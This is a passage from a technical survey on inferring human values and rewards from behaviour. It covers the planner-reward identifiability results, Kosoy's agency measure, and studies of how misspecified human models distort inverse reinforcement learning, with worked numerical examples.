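The planner-reward pair $(-P,-r)$ produces the same policy as $(P,r)$, since the two minus signs cancel. It describes a woman who hates swimming and tries to get as much of what she hates as she can, with the same lapses. A program that minimises a number is about as short as one that maximises it, so simplicity doesn't favour either account.

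These results are theorems, but they depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair takes one character to describe and every other pair takes a million. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which instructions such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing a sign are short. Researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but ordinary ones seem to meet this condition.

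It is only a conjecture that sensible pairs are more complex than the absurd ones. To describe a person's biases, a planner has to specify how large they are and, for example, why an irrelevant number influences the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that much of this information isn't in the policy. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and someone may judge her own values differently when the questions in a questionnaire come in a different order. So whoever splits the policy into a planner and a reward function has to add their own judgements, which lengthen the description.

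That argument is plausible but informal. If the conjecture were false, simplicity would still not help, because a sensible pair would at best tie with the absurd ones and with its own reverse. A penalty for computing time doesn't solve the problem either, since a planner that ignores the reward runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but an analyst could still meet that requirement by splitting the states into two groups and using the first pair in one group and the second pair in the other.

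### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge what others want and when they are making a mistake, and these judgements often agree. The theorems apply to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a mistake, and compare their result to David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

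One such assumption is that people don't systematically work against their own wishes, which excludes the reversed pair. The theory that people weigh the benefits of thinking against its effort includes this assumption. Another assumption is that regret is evidence of a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann hope to infer the rest from a few assumptions of this kind and enough data.

They also consider looking inside the person. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only an unlikely pair of tens would beat her, but Bob is playing with great confidence. She bets. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The same bet fits two exactly opposite reward functions. If we could read her mental program, we might find that it calculates probabilities from the cards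 and bets when she is likely to win, which would suggest that she wants the money. If it instead uses Bob's behaviour and bets when she is likely to lose, that would suggest that she wants to flatter him.

This is a good reason to use brain recordings as well as choices, but someone still has to decide which part of the brain represents "likely to win". Armstrong and Mindermann accept that interpreting a brain this way raises the old problem of how symbols get their meaning. Researchers can record the same dopamine signal very precisely, for example, and still disagree about what it represents.

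The assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. Suppose a machine alters a woman's brain so that she devotes herself to collecting stamps. If the analyst assumes she is always rational, her behaviour shows that she now wants stamps, and the machine has served her well. If he assumes she is rational only when nobody interferes with her, the machine has overridden what she wants. Both accounts predict everything she does, before and after the change.

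### Kosoy's agency measure

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann and maintains that behaviour can reveal a utility function. She proposes a measure of how far a policy deserves to be called an agent. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest description of a policy or a utility function, and let $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]$ be the expected utility of policy $\pi$. If the agent's beliefs about the world are known, the measure is

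$$g(\pi)=\max_{U}\left[\min_{\pi':\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]}K(\pi')\;-\;K(U)\right]$$

For each utility function, the analyst finds the simplest policy that does at least as well as the observed one and subtracts the length of the utility function from the length of that policy. The function with the largest difference is the best candidate for what the agent wants. A fuller version of the method also searches over the agent's possible beliefs and penalises contrived ones.

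For example, suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe winning at chess, and at least 50,000 bits to describe a policy that wins as often as a strong player does.

| Utility function | Simplest policy that does as well | Length of the function | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 50,000 | 1,000 | 49,000 |
| Making exactly the moves she makes | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Losing | 10 | 1,000 | −990 |

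The contrived function in the second row scores zero because it is as long as the policy it explains. The reversed function scores even lower because a player who resigns immediately loses more often than she does.

The measure therefore rules out absurd accounts of the player that simplicity alone did not. This doesn't refute the theorems, because Kosoy has added the assumption that agents are good at getting what they want. This is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann ask for, and it is more precise than most. Its weakness is that it favours goals a person achieves over goals she has but fails to achieve. For a smoker who keeps trying to quit, a utility function that rewards smoking might well score higher than one that rewards quitting.

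The chess figures also depend on counting a long calculation as complex. If only the length of the program counted, every chess player would score low, because a short program can play perfectly by trying every possible continuation to the end of the game. Kosoy plans to replace $K$ with a measure that includes computing time. Nobody can calculate $K$ exactly, but MacDermott and colleagues provide algorithms for computing their measure of goal-directedness.

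#### Whether the answer is unique

Kosoy doesn't expect everything to have a unique utility function, and gives a rock as an example of something that has none. She conjectured that an ideal agent with unlimited computing power does have one, in a limited sense. If its policy is optimal for two utility functions, then around any course of events one function should be a rescaled version of the other. She later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

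The conjecture that an agent's behaviour determines its utility function up to rescaling fails because behaviour doesn't depend on how the agent ranks outcomes it always avoids. An analyst can take the true utility function and assign 0 to everything that follows an action the agent never takes. The policy is still optimal, but the two functions may disagree completely about the value of what would have happened next. The conjecture still fails if actions are excluded from the utility function. Suppose an agent wants the longest possible run of successes, and one action always gives it the best chance of the next success. It will take that action whether each further success is worth half as much as the one before or a third as much, and no rescaling turns one of these functions into the other. This policy is extremely simple, however, so a version of the conjecture that covers only highly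 agentic policies could still be true.

People are far from ideal agents, and Kosoy acknowledges that this creates a dilemma. An analyst can presumably infer an agent's utility function exactly only if the agent is perfect, and a perfect agent needs no help. If the agent is imperfect, errors in the inferred function may outweigh the benefit of having a machine pursue it more competently. She suggests giving the machine an advantage that could make up for these errors, such as the ability to run computations that the person can't.

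*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* raises a doubt about applying any such measure to people. It defines an agent's "telos" as the difference between the complexity of its behaviour and the complexity of the simplest utility function that corresponds to that behaviour. People may have little telos, because a list of their evolved adaptations might describe their decisions about as briefly as any utility function could. A taste for sugar, a fear of heights and a habit of copying one's neighbours could each be a separate entry on the list. Nobody has measured, for a whole person, whether a single function can replace many such entries.

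### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano reached a conclusion close to Armstrong and Mindermann's without using their theorems. In "The easy goal inference problem is still hard", he imagines an analyst with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations. The analyst only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem because it removes every difficulty of collecting data and computing, but he argues that researchers still don't know how to solve it.

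The table is enough to build a machine that imitates the person. A machine meant to make better decisions than she does also needs a model of human error, to identify which of her decisions were mistakes. In most sciences, researchers can improve a model by checking its predictions. But the table already predicts everything she does, so a better model of error won't predict her behaviour more accurately. If an analyst wrongly classifies her love of gambling as a miscalculation, he can't discover his mistake by observing her future bets.

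Christiano thinks separating people's wishes from their errors matters less for narrow tasks, where a crude model that treats errors as random may be good enough. It matters most when we want a machine to do far better than people, because its decisions then depend heavily on how the analyst separated the two.

Kosoy is more optimistic about finding that line. She has argued that if thousands of brilliant people spent generations studying a cooperative alien species, they would probably come to understand what it valued, even without sharing the aliens' values or biases. If so, there is a method, and we could in principle write it down and have a machine carry it out. The argument makes it plausible that a solution exists, but the human researchers would bring their own normative assumptions, and we would have to write those down too.

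### What a known architecture would supply

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem implies that some planner and some reward function always reproduce what a person does. The claim that people resemble reinforcement-learning agents is therefore informative only if it specifies one planner $P$ that fits many people in many environments, with a reward function for each person that stays the same when her environment changes.

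Such a planner would exclude all three absurd pairs in the table. A planner that ignores rewards would make everyone behave alike. The other two planners consider only immediate rewards, and with the reward functions in the table, the woman would keep boarding the bus after its route had changed. The analyst could fix this by including the timetable in the state, but would then need new rewards for every timetable.

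With $P$, he could run the inference in the bus example on real people. He would obtain each person's reward function up to scale, potential shaping and its values in situations she can never reach. He could narrow down the shaping by observing her in varied environments. He could also predict what she would do in new circumstances.

He still couldn't be sure that the function he recovered was what she wanted. Let $f$ be any reversible change to reward functions, and let $f^{-1}$ undo it. Define a second planner by $P_f(r)=P(f(r))$. Then

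$$P_f\left(f^{-1}(r)\right)=P(r)=\pi$$

The second planner also fits everyone in every environment, with different reward functions. $f$ could reverse all the signs, though hardly anyone would take that seriously. It could also add 2 to the reward of every swim. Then either people judge swims correctly and this woman gets 10 from hers, or people always expect 2 more from a swim than they get and she gets 8. The second account is only slightly more complicated, and people may well make that kind of error.

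Both accounts predict the same behaviour, so either can be used for forecasting. But an assistant that chooses for her between the beach and a concert worth 9 needs to know which is true. It could ask her after a swim whether she enjoyed it as much as she expected, but to act on her answer, it would have to assume that what she says afterwards is better evidence of her values than what she chose beforehand.

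## How a slightly wrong agent model affects the recovered values

No agent model will fit a person exactly, so an analyst needs to know how much an error in the assumed planner distorts the recovered reward function. Suppose a woman can choose a reward of 1 now or a reward of 3 two steps later. Her discount factor is 0.5 per step, so the later reward is worth 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 to her now, and she takes the 1. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 expects her to wait for any later reward above 1/0.81, or about 1.23, so he concludes that the later reward is less than 1.23 when it is actually 3.

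More data can make his conclusion more precise without making it right. Suppose she chooses by the softmax rule with an inverse temperature of 1, and he knows this. Over many choices she waits 44% of the time, from which he infers that the later reward has a present value of 0.75. He divides this by 0.81 and gets 0.93, so he believes the later reward is the smaller of the two. An assistant that relied on his estimate and could give her either reward today would give her the wrong one.

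A smaller error distorts the recovered value less. If he had assumed a discount factor of 0.52, he would have inferred 2.77. But errors in discounting compound with delay. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 when the true one is 0.89 underestimates a reward two steps away by about 2%, and a reward 100 steps away by a factor of three.

### Which errors an assumed planner tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, identify which errors are harmless. Let $P$ be a person's true planner, $\hat P$ the assumed one and $r$ her reward function. With unlimited data, the observer infers some reward function $\hat r$ with $\hat P(\hat r)=P(r)$. The assumed planner is ε-robust to the true one if, for every $r$, all such $\hat r$ lie within distance ε of $r$. The full definition also requires that the two planners differ,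 that the assumed one can produce every policy the true one can, and that it recovers rewards to within ε when it is correct.

Skalse and Abate standardise two reward functions before measuring the distance between them. They remove potential shaping and any other change that doesn't affect the ranking of policies, rescale what remains to length 1, and take half the ordinary distance between the results. This distance is 0 if both functions rank all policies in the same way, and it can't exceed 1. The ordinary distance between the original rewards would be misleading, because multiplying every reward by 100 moves a reward function far away without changing any preference, and two functions with tiny values can be very close but rank everything in opposite orders.

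Suppose a woman picks a drink every day, and her rewards for tea, coffee and juice are 3, 2 and 1. We standardise these rewards by subtracting their average and dividing the resulting vector by its length, which gives $(1,0,-1)/\sqrt2$.

| Recovered rewards for tea, coffee and juice | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|
| 6, 4, 2 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 |

A distance of 0.5 is therefore a serious error, equivalent in this case to confusing her favourite drink with her second choice.

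Their main theorem covers any assumed planner that, like softmax, gives the same policy only to reward functions at distance 0 from each other. If the two planners differ, then

$$\hat P\text{ is ε-robust to }P\iff P(r)=\hat P(t(r))\ \text{ for some }t\text{ with } d(r,t(r))\le\varepsilon\text{ for all }r$$

Here $t$ is a function that changes one reward function into another. An error is harmless if it makes the person behave exactly as someone with slightly different tastes would, and if this holds whatever her tastes are. The last condition is hard to meet. Suppose people overrate every swim by 2% when they choose, and the observer doesn't know it. Someone who gets 100 from a swim and 101 from a concert will choose the swim, because she expects 102 from it. The observer then recovers the opposite of her true ranking, which is a distance of 1 if these are her only options. She loses only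 1 out of 101 by swimming, but the distance does not measure how much is at stake, only whether the ranking is right.

#### Temperature, discounting and beliefs

If an observer assumes that an agent chooses actions by softmax, a wrong inverse temperature only rescales the recovered rewards. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that this is the only error the softmax model is robust to if the observer wants the exact ranking of all policies. If the observer only wants to know which policies are best for the agent, the model is robust to many more errors, provided the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

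Suppose the tea drinker follows the ε-greedy rule, taking tea 80% of the time and coffee and juice 10% each. An observer who assumes softmax will infer correctly that she likes tea best, but wrongly that she likes coffee and juice equally. The inferred values are then at a distance of about 0.26 from her true ones. By contrast, Skalse and Abate show that assuming people never make errors isn't robust to any misspecification, because if she always chose tea, an observer couldn't tell how the other drinks compare.

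Their results on discounting are much more pessimistic. In the 2024 paper, they proved that an observer with a nearly correct discount factor is not guaranteed to recover a similar ranking of policies, as they had presumed in the 2022 paper that it would. If the assumed discount factor differs from the true one at all, the planner is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This holds for softmax, perfect optimisation and every other planner whose choices do not change under potential shaping, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

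A small error in the agent model can matter a lot when large rewards nearly cancel. Suppose a woman with a discount factor of 0.9 can accept a loss of 901 now for a gain of 1,000 at the next step. The trade is worth −901 + 900 = −1 to her, so she usually declines. An observer who knows the loss but assumes a discount factor of 0.89 infers from her choices a gain of 900/0.89, or about 1,011. With that gain and her true discount factor, the trade appears to be worth about +9, so someone using the recovered rewards to act for her would accept a trade she would rather avoid. If the loss had been 2 and the gain 1, the same error would have changed almost nothing.

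Skalse and Abate prove the same result for errors about transition probabilities. Suppose a woman values a prize at 50 and believes that a raffle ticket wins it 2% of the time, when it really wins 1%. She values the ticket at 1, so an observer who assumes that she knows the true odds infers that she values the prize at 100. An observer with a perfect model of the environment can still make this mistake, because her choices depend on her beliefs about the environment.

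Small errors in the policy itself can also be serious. Suppose the tea drinker hardly cares what she drinks, and her rewards are 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001. Under softmax with an inverse temperature of 1, she picks tea 33.37% of the time and juice 33.30%. Someone with the opposite tastes would reverse these percentages, so an error of less than a tenth of a percentage point is enough to mistake one person for the other. Skalse and Abate prove that no planner whose policy changes continuously with the rewards can guarantee a distance below 1 against such perturbations. This result applies to softmax, and it matters even when the planner is right, because an observer with a finite record knows the policy only approximately. However, an assistant that gave the tea drinker the wrong drink would do her little harm, since her rewards are so close together.

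These theorems describe the worst reward function an observer might face. Some of them no longer apply if the observer has good reason to rule out the reward functions that cause the problem. For example, if he knows that all the reward comes from a single step, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best, so assuming the wrong discount factor does no harm in that respect. People's rewards are not that simple, and any restriction must still include the true reward function. The theorems show that the observer needs knowledge of this kind, but they don't show how large the error would be for a typical person.

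### Conditions under which small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they too begin with a worst case. They describe the reward function by a list of parameters $\theta$ and measure its error by squared distance. They measure the human model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability of a person's action to the probability the model gives it.

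In the worst case, for any record of continuous actions, such as steering angles, and any assumed model, it is possible to construct a person whose behaviour diverges arbitrarily little from the model, but for whom the squared error in the recovered reward exceeds half of the largest possible value. Her behaviour differs from the model only at the recorded actions. For instance, if the record shows that a driver turned the wheel by exactly 3.172 degrees, the constructed driver could have an extremely narrow peak of probability at that angle. The peak contains so little probability that it barely affects the divergence, but it determines which reward function best explains the record.

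Hong and colleagues consider such people unrealistic, because real drivers who often turn the wheel by 3.172 degrees also turn it by 3.171. They therefore add two assumptions. One is that a single reward function fits the data best under the true model. The other is strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. Intuitively, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more attractive again. Under these assumptions,

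$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot|s)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the person's policy, $\hat\pi$ is the policy that the model predicts for her true reward function, and the average on the right is over the states she visits. Better models then lower the limit on the error in the reward.

The bound is useful only if the observer can rule out very strong preferences in advance. Suppose a woman repeatedly chooses between A and B. Let $\theta$ be how much more she likes A, and suppose the observer knows that it lies between −3 and 3. Its true value is 1, so softmax with an inverse temperature of 1 predicts that she picks A 73% of the time, but she actually picks it 70% of the time. The divergence is about 0.0024 and $c$ is about 0.045, so the bound limits the error to about 0.33. The observer infers $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$,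 an error of 0.15. If he knew only that $\theta$ lies between −6 and 6, $c$ would be much smaller and the bound would be about 1.4, which is larger than the difference he wants to measure.

Skalse and Abate object to both assumptions and to the measure of error. They argue that several reward functions usually fit equally well, that nobody has established how often strong log-concavity holds, and that the ranking can be reversed even when the squared distance is small. Hong and colleagues concede part of this. They treat the first problem as separate from theirs, and give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails.

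They also tested their conclusion in grid worlds and in the game Lunar Lander, in which the player controls a spacecraft continuously. With simulated biases that were likely to meet their conditions, small errors in the human model did not cause large errors in the recovered reward. They then derived a bias from demonstrations by real people and reported the same result. A bias derived from real behaviour is better evidence than an invented one, but steering a simulated spacecraft involves one narrow goal, so the result is only weak evidence about recovering a person's values in general.

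The two sets of results are compatible because Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that covers every reward function, while Hong and colleagues consider average errors after excluding awkward cases. In the opening example, an observer who assumes 0.52 instead of 0.5 does well, as Hong and colleagues would expect. Skalse and Abate are concerned with cases like that of a person whose large costs and benefits nearly cancel. Neither group has settled the empirical question of which description fits more of human life.

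### Simulated people with known biases

Researchers can't directly check the rewards they infer from real people's behaviour, because they have no independent record of the true ones. Asking people doesn't solve the problem, since interpreting their answers also requires assumptions about their biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people whose rewards and biases they had chosen.

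They produced biases by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Their simulated people included some who chose with softmax noise, looked only a few steps ahead, discounted too steeply or hyperbolically, overestimated their control over events, expected good outcomes too often, felt losses more than gains, or cared only about the best moment of an experience. The simplest environments were 20 random worlds, each with ten states, two actions and rewards in three of the states. Each reward could take four values, so there were 64 possible reward functions.

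The researchers scored an observer by the probability he gave to the true reward function after watching up to 30 steps. An observer who ignored the behaviour and treated all 64 possible reward functions as equally likely would give the true one a probability of 1/64, or about 1.6%. An observer who wrongly treated a biased person as merely noisy could do worse. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond her horizon. The observer assumes that she knows about both, so he concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one, and he becomes more confident in this mistake with every further step of the same kind.

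When the observer knew the bias exactly, he could often infer the reward better from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. This was true for at least one setting of every type of bias except the one based on prospect theory. A rational person may do the same thing under many different reward functions. In a grid with a dangerous hole, for example, she keeps away from the hole whichever of two rewards is larger, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

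The same effect appeared in a driving simulation where a car approaches traffic and can merge between two other cars. The four possible reward functions differed in how much the driver cared about speed and other things.

| Steps the driver looks ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward function | Similarity of estimated and true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
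| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

The similarity comes from a second inference method, where a value of 1 would be a perfect match in direction. With a horizon of seven steps, drivers merged similarly whatever they wanted, so the observer learned almost nothing beyond the 25% he started with. Short-sighted drivers who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake, which revealed their preference.

Random errors can provide information about a person's preferences. A perfectly rational woman who prefers tea to coffee always takes tea, however slight her preference. If she chooses by softmax instead, how often she takes coffee shows how slight her preference is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward function, while softmax behaviour identifies it completely.

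An imperfect model of a person's biases can still help an observer recover their values. In many of the simulations, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength worked much better than assuming noise. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a limited horizon and steep discounting, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. These results are compatible with the theorem that any error in the discount factor can be serious, because the theorem relies on large cancelling rewards. The simulations left little room for such rewards, with only 64 candidates and rewards in three states.

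These experiments used simulated people with one bias each, whereas real people have several at once, including some that nobody has described. Even so, the comparison with a baseline that does no inference shows that softmax is not always a safe default.

### Learning the bias together with the reward

An observer who doesn't know a person's biases can try to estimate them from the same choices as her rewards. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, took this approach for people who have false beliefs or whose choices are inconsistent over time. For an unknown discount factor, the observer applies Bayes' rule to both unknowns at once:

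$$\Pr(r,\beta\,|\,\text{data})\;\propto\;\Pr(r)\,\Pr(\beta)\prod_t\pi_{r,\beta}(a_t|s_t)$$

The woman in the opening example shows how this can work. Suppose the observer sees her choose between 1 now and the other reward $R$ at several delays, and knows that her inverse temperature is 1. She waits 62% of the time when the delay is one step and 44% when it is two. The logarithms of the odds are 0.5 and −0.25, so

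$$\beta R-1=0.5,\qquad \beta^2R-1=-0.25$$

Dividing $\beta^2R=0.75$ by $\beta R=1.5$ gives $\beta=0.5$, so $R=3$. The second delay is needed because the first gives only the product $\beta R$. A third delay tests the model, which predicts that she will wait three steps 35% of the time. If she waits 45% of the time, she isn't an exponential discounter with these rewards.

The method works because the observer considered only a narrow family of planners and assumed that $R$ stays the same at every delay. If he also allowed planners that ignore rewards or minimise them, the same percentages would no longer single out $R=3$, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result still holds.

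Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to infer rewards without assuming particular biases in advance. They trained a differentiable planner, a neural network that imitates planning and can be adjusted in small steps, to reproduce how simulated demonstrators turn rewards into actions. Learning the planner could recover rewards better than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing exact planning with a neural network introduced errors much larger than this gain. The researchers recommend combining flexible learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

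According to Chan and colleagues, Shah's team attributed the small gain to the neural network being more brittle than exact planning. Chan and colleagues' simulations fit this explanation, since they used exact planning and a correct model of the bias helped a great deal. If the explanation is right, better networks might make the approach practical, but it would still need assumptions about which planners are plausible.

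The choice of situation can also reduce the dependence on a model of human error. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, studied repeated yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, in which the observer wants to know how a person weighs one kind of mistake against another. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance that they are ill exceeds 20%. At that threshold the two expected losses are equal:

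$$0.2\times\text{loss from a missed illness}=0.8\times\text{loss from needless treatment}$$

Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever she thinks their chance of being ill is above 20%. If she is choosing optimally, she regards a missed illness as four times as bad as needless treatment. If every patient were either almost certainly ill or almost certainly healthy, an observer couldn't locate her threshold. Laidlaw and Russell prove that more uncertain decisions make the preference easier to identify. With enough uncertainty, an observer can recover the exact trade-off even from someone who decides suboptimally. Their result is theoretical and covers separate decisions, so it leaves out planning.

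### People who are still learning

These methods all treat the person's policy as fixed, but someone choosing films on a new streaming service is still finding out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer about such a person from her actions, without seeing the rewards she receives.

The first assumption is only that the person's average regret vanishes over time. An observer can then find out what is best for her by predicting that her last choice was the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, his total regret from following this prediction is at most 1 more than hers, or 1 more for each state if there are several. With one state, if her total regret over 10,000 choices is 100, his is at most 101.

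An observer generally can't learn from a person's choices how much she values each option. Suppose she always picks the first of three films. She has no regret if that film has a reward of 1 and the others 0, but she also has none if all three are equally good. The observer can't distinguish the two cases, so in at least one of them his error will stay large however long he watches.

This limits Kosoy's argument from vanishing regret. Even if people's average regret vanishes, their behaviour may reveal only what they like best in each situation. An assistant also needs to know how they rank the other options, because the best option may be unavailable or too expensive.

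Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result by assuming that the woman chooses by softmax from her current estimates, and that these approach the true rewards quickly enough. The observer can then treat her overall choice frequencies as if they came from a fixed softmax policy. For example, suppose the true rewards of two restaurants differ by 1. For her first 100 visits she can't tell them apart and picks each half the time, and from then on she picks the better one 73% of the time. After 1,000 visits, her overall frequencies imply a difference of about 0.89, and after 10,000 they imply 0.99.

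Under the same assumption, the researchers prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero if the learner keeps choosing every option often enough. The bound is weak if the learner rarely picks some of them. The observer must also know the learner's inverse temperature, and the average reward must be fixed in advance because choices can't reveal it. In tasks with several states, the observer recovers the values of actions, which combine immediate reward with what comes later. The work is theoretical and includes no data from people. The researchers also note that a learner who makes softmax choices from exactly correct values is not a realistic model of someone with limited computing power.

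### Sets of rewards instead of a single answer

Another response is to avoid naming a detailed planner and to assume only a limit on how badly people do. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, consider several demonstrators who perform the same task imperfectly. For each demonstrator $k$, the observer declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far her behaviour falls short of the best possible. He then keeps every reward function that respects all the limits:

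$$\max_{\pi}J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_k)\le\epsilon_k\quad\text{for all }k$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$, with later steps counting less.

Suppose a task is a repeated choice between A and B, whose true rewards are 0.7 and 0.3. To fix the scale, the observer considers only non-negative rewards that sum to 1. One demonstrator picks A 80% of the time, so her average reward is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 below that of the best policy. The observer sets the limit on her shortfall at exactly this value. The reward for A can then exceed the reward for B by at most 0.4, and B can exceed A by at most 0.1. A second demonstrator picks A 95% of the time, with a limit of 0.02. Including her lowers the most that B can exceed A to about 0.02. Equal rewards for both options still fit both demonstrators, so the observer needs another rule to choose a useful estimate from the remaining possibilities.

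Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible reward functions. Kim and colleagues also prove that if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the truly best policy and their limits are small, that policy is nearly optimal under every reward function left in the set. A second guarantee holds even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided they are varied enough that each seriously wrong reward function would make at least one of them look worse than her limit allows. They also construct cases in which softmax-based inference and a method based on ranking the demonstrators stay wrong by a fixed amount, while the bound on their own method's error becomes arbitrarily small.

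Both guarantees depend on the declared limits being true. If the observer had declared 0.05 instead of 0.08 for the first demonstrator, he would have concluded that A exceeds B by at most 0.25, which excludes the true rewards. He can declare generous limits to be safe, but then the set may be too large to guide an assistant. The method therefore replaces an assumption about how people err with one about how much reward they lose by erring, which is hard to judge without already knowing what they want.

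Kim and colleagues ran experiments in a grid world and on fine-tuning language models, where it is reasonable to assume the demonstrators share a goal. Pooling demonstrators in this way works less well for personal values. If one woman prefers music and another prefers law, intersecting their sets of reward functions will leave either nothing or a reward function that describes neither of them.
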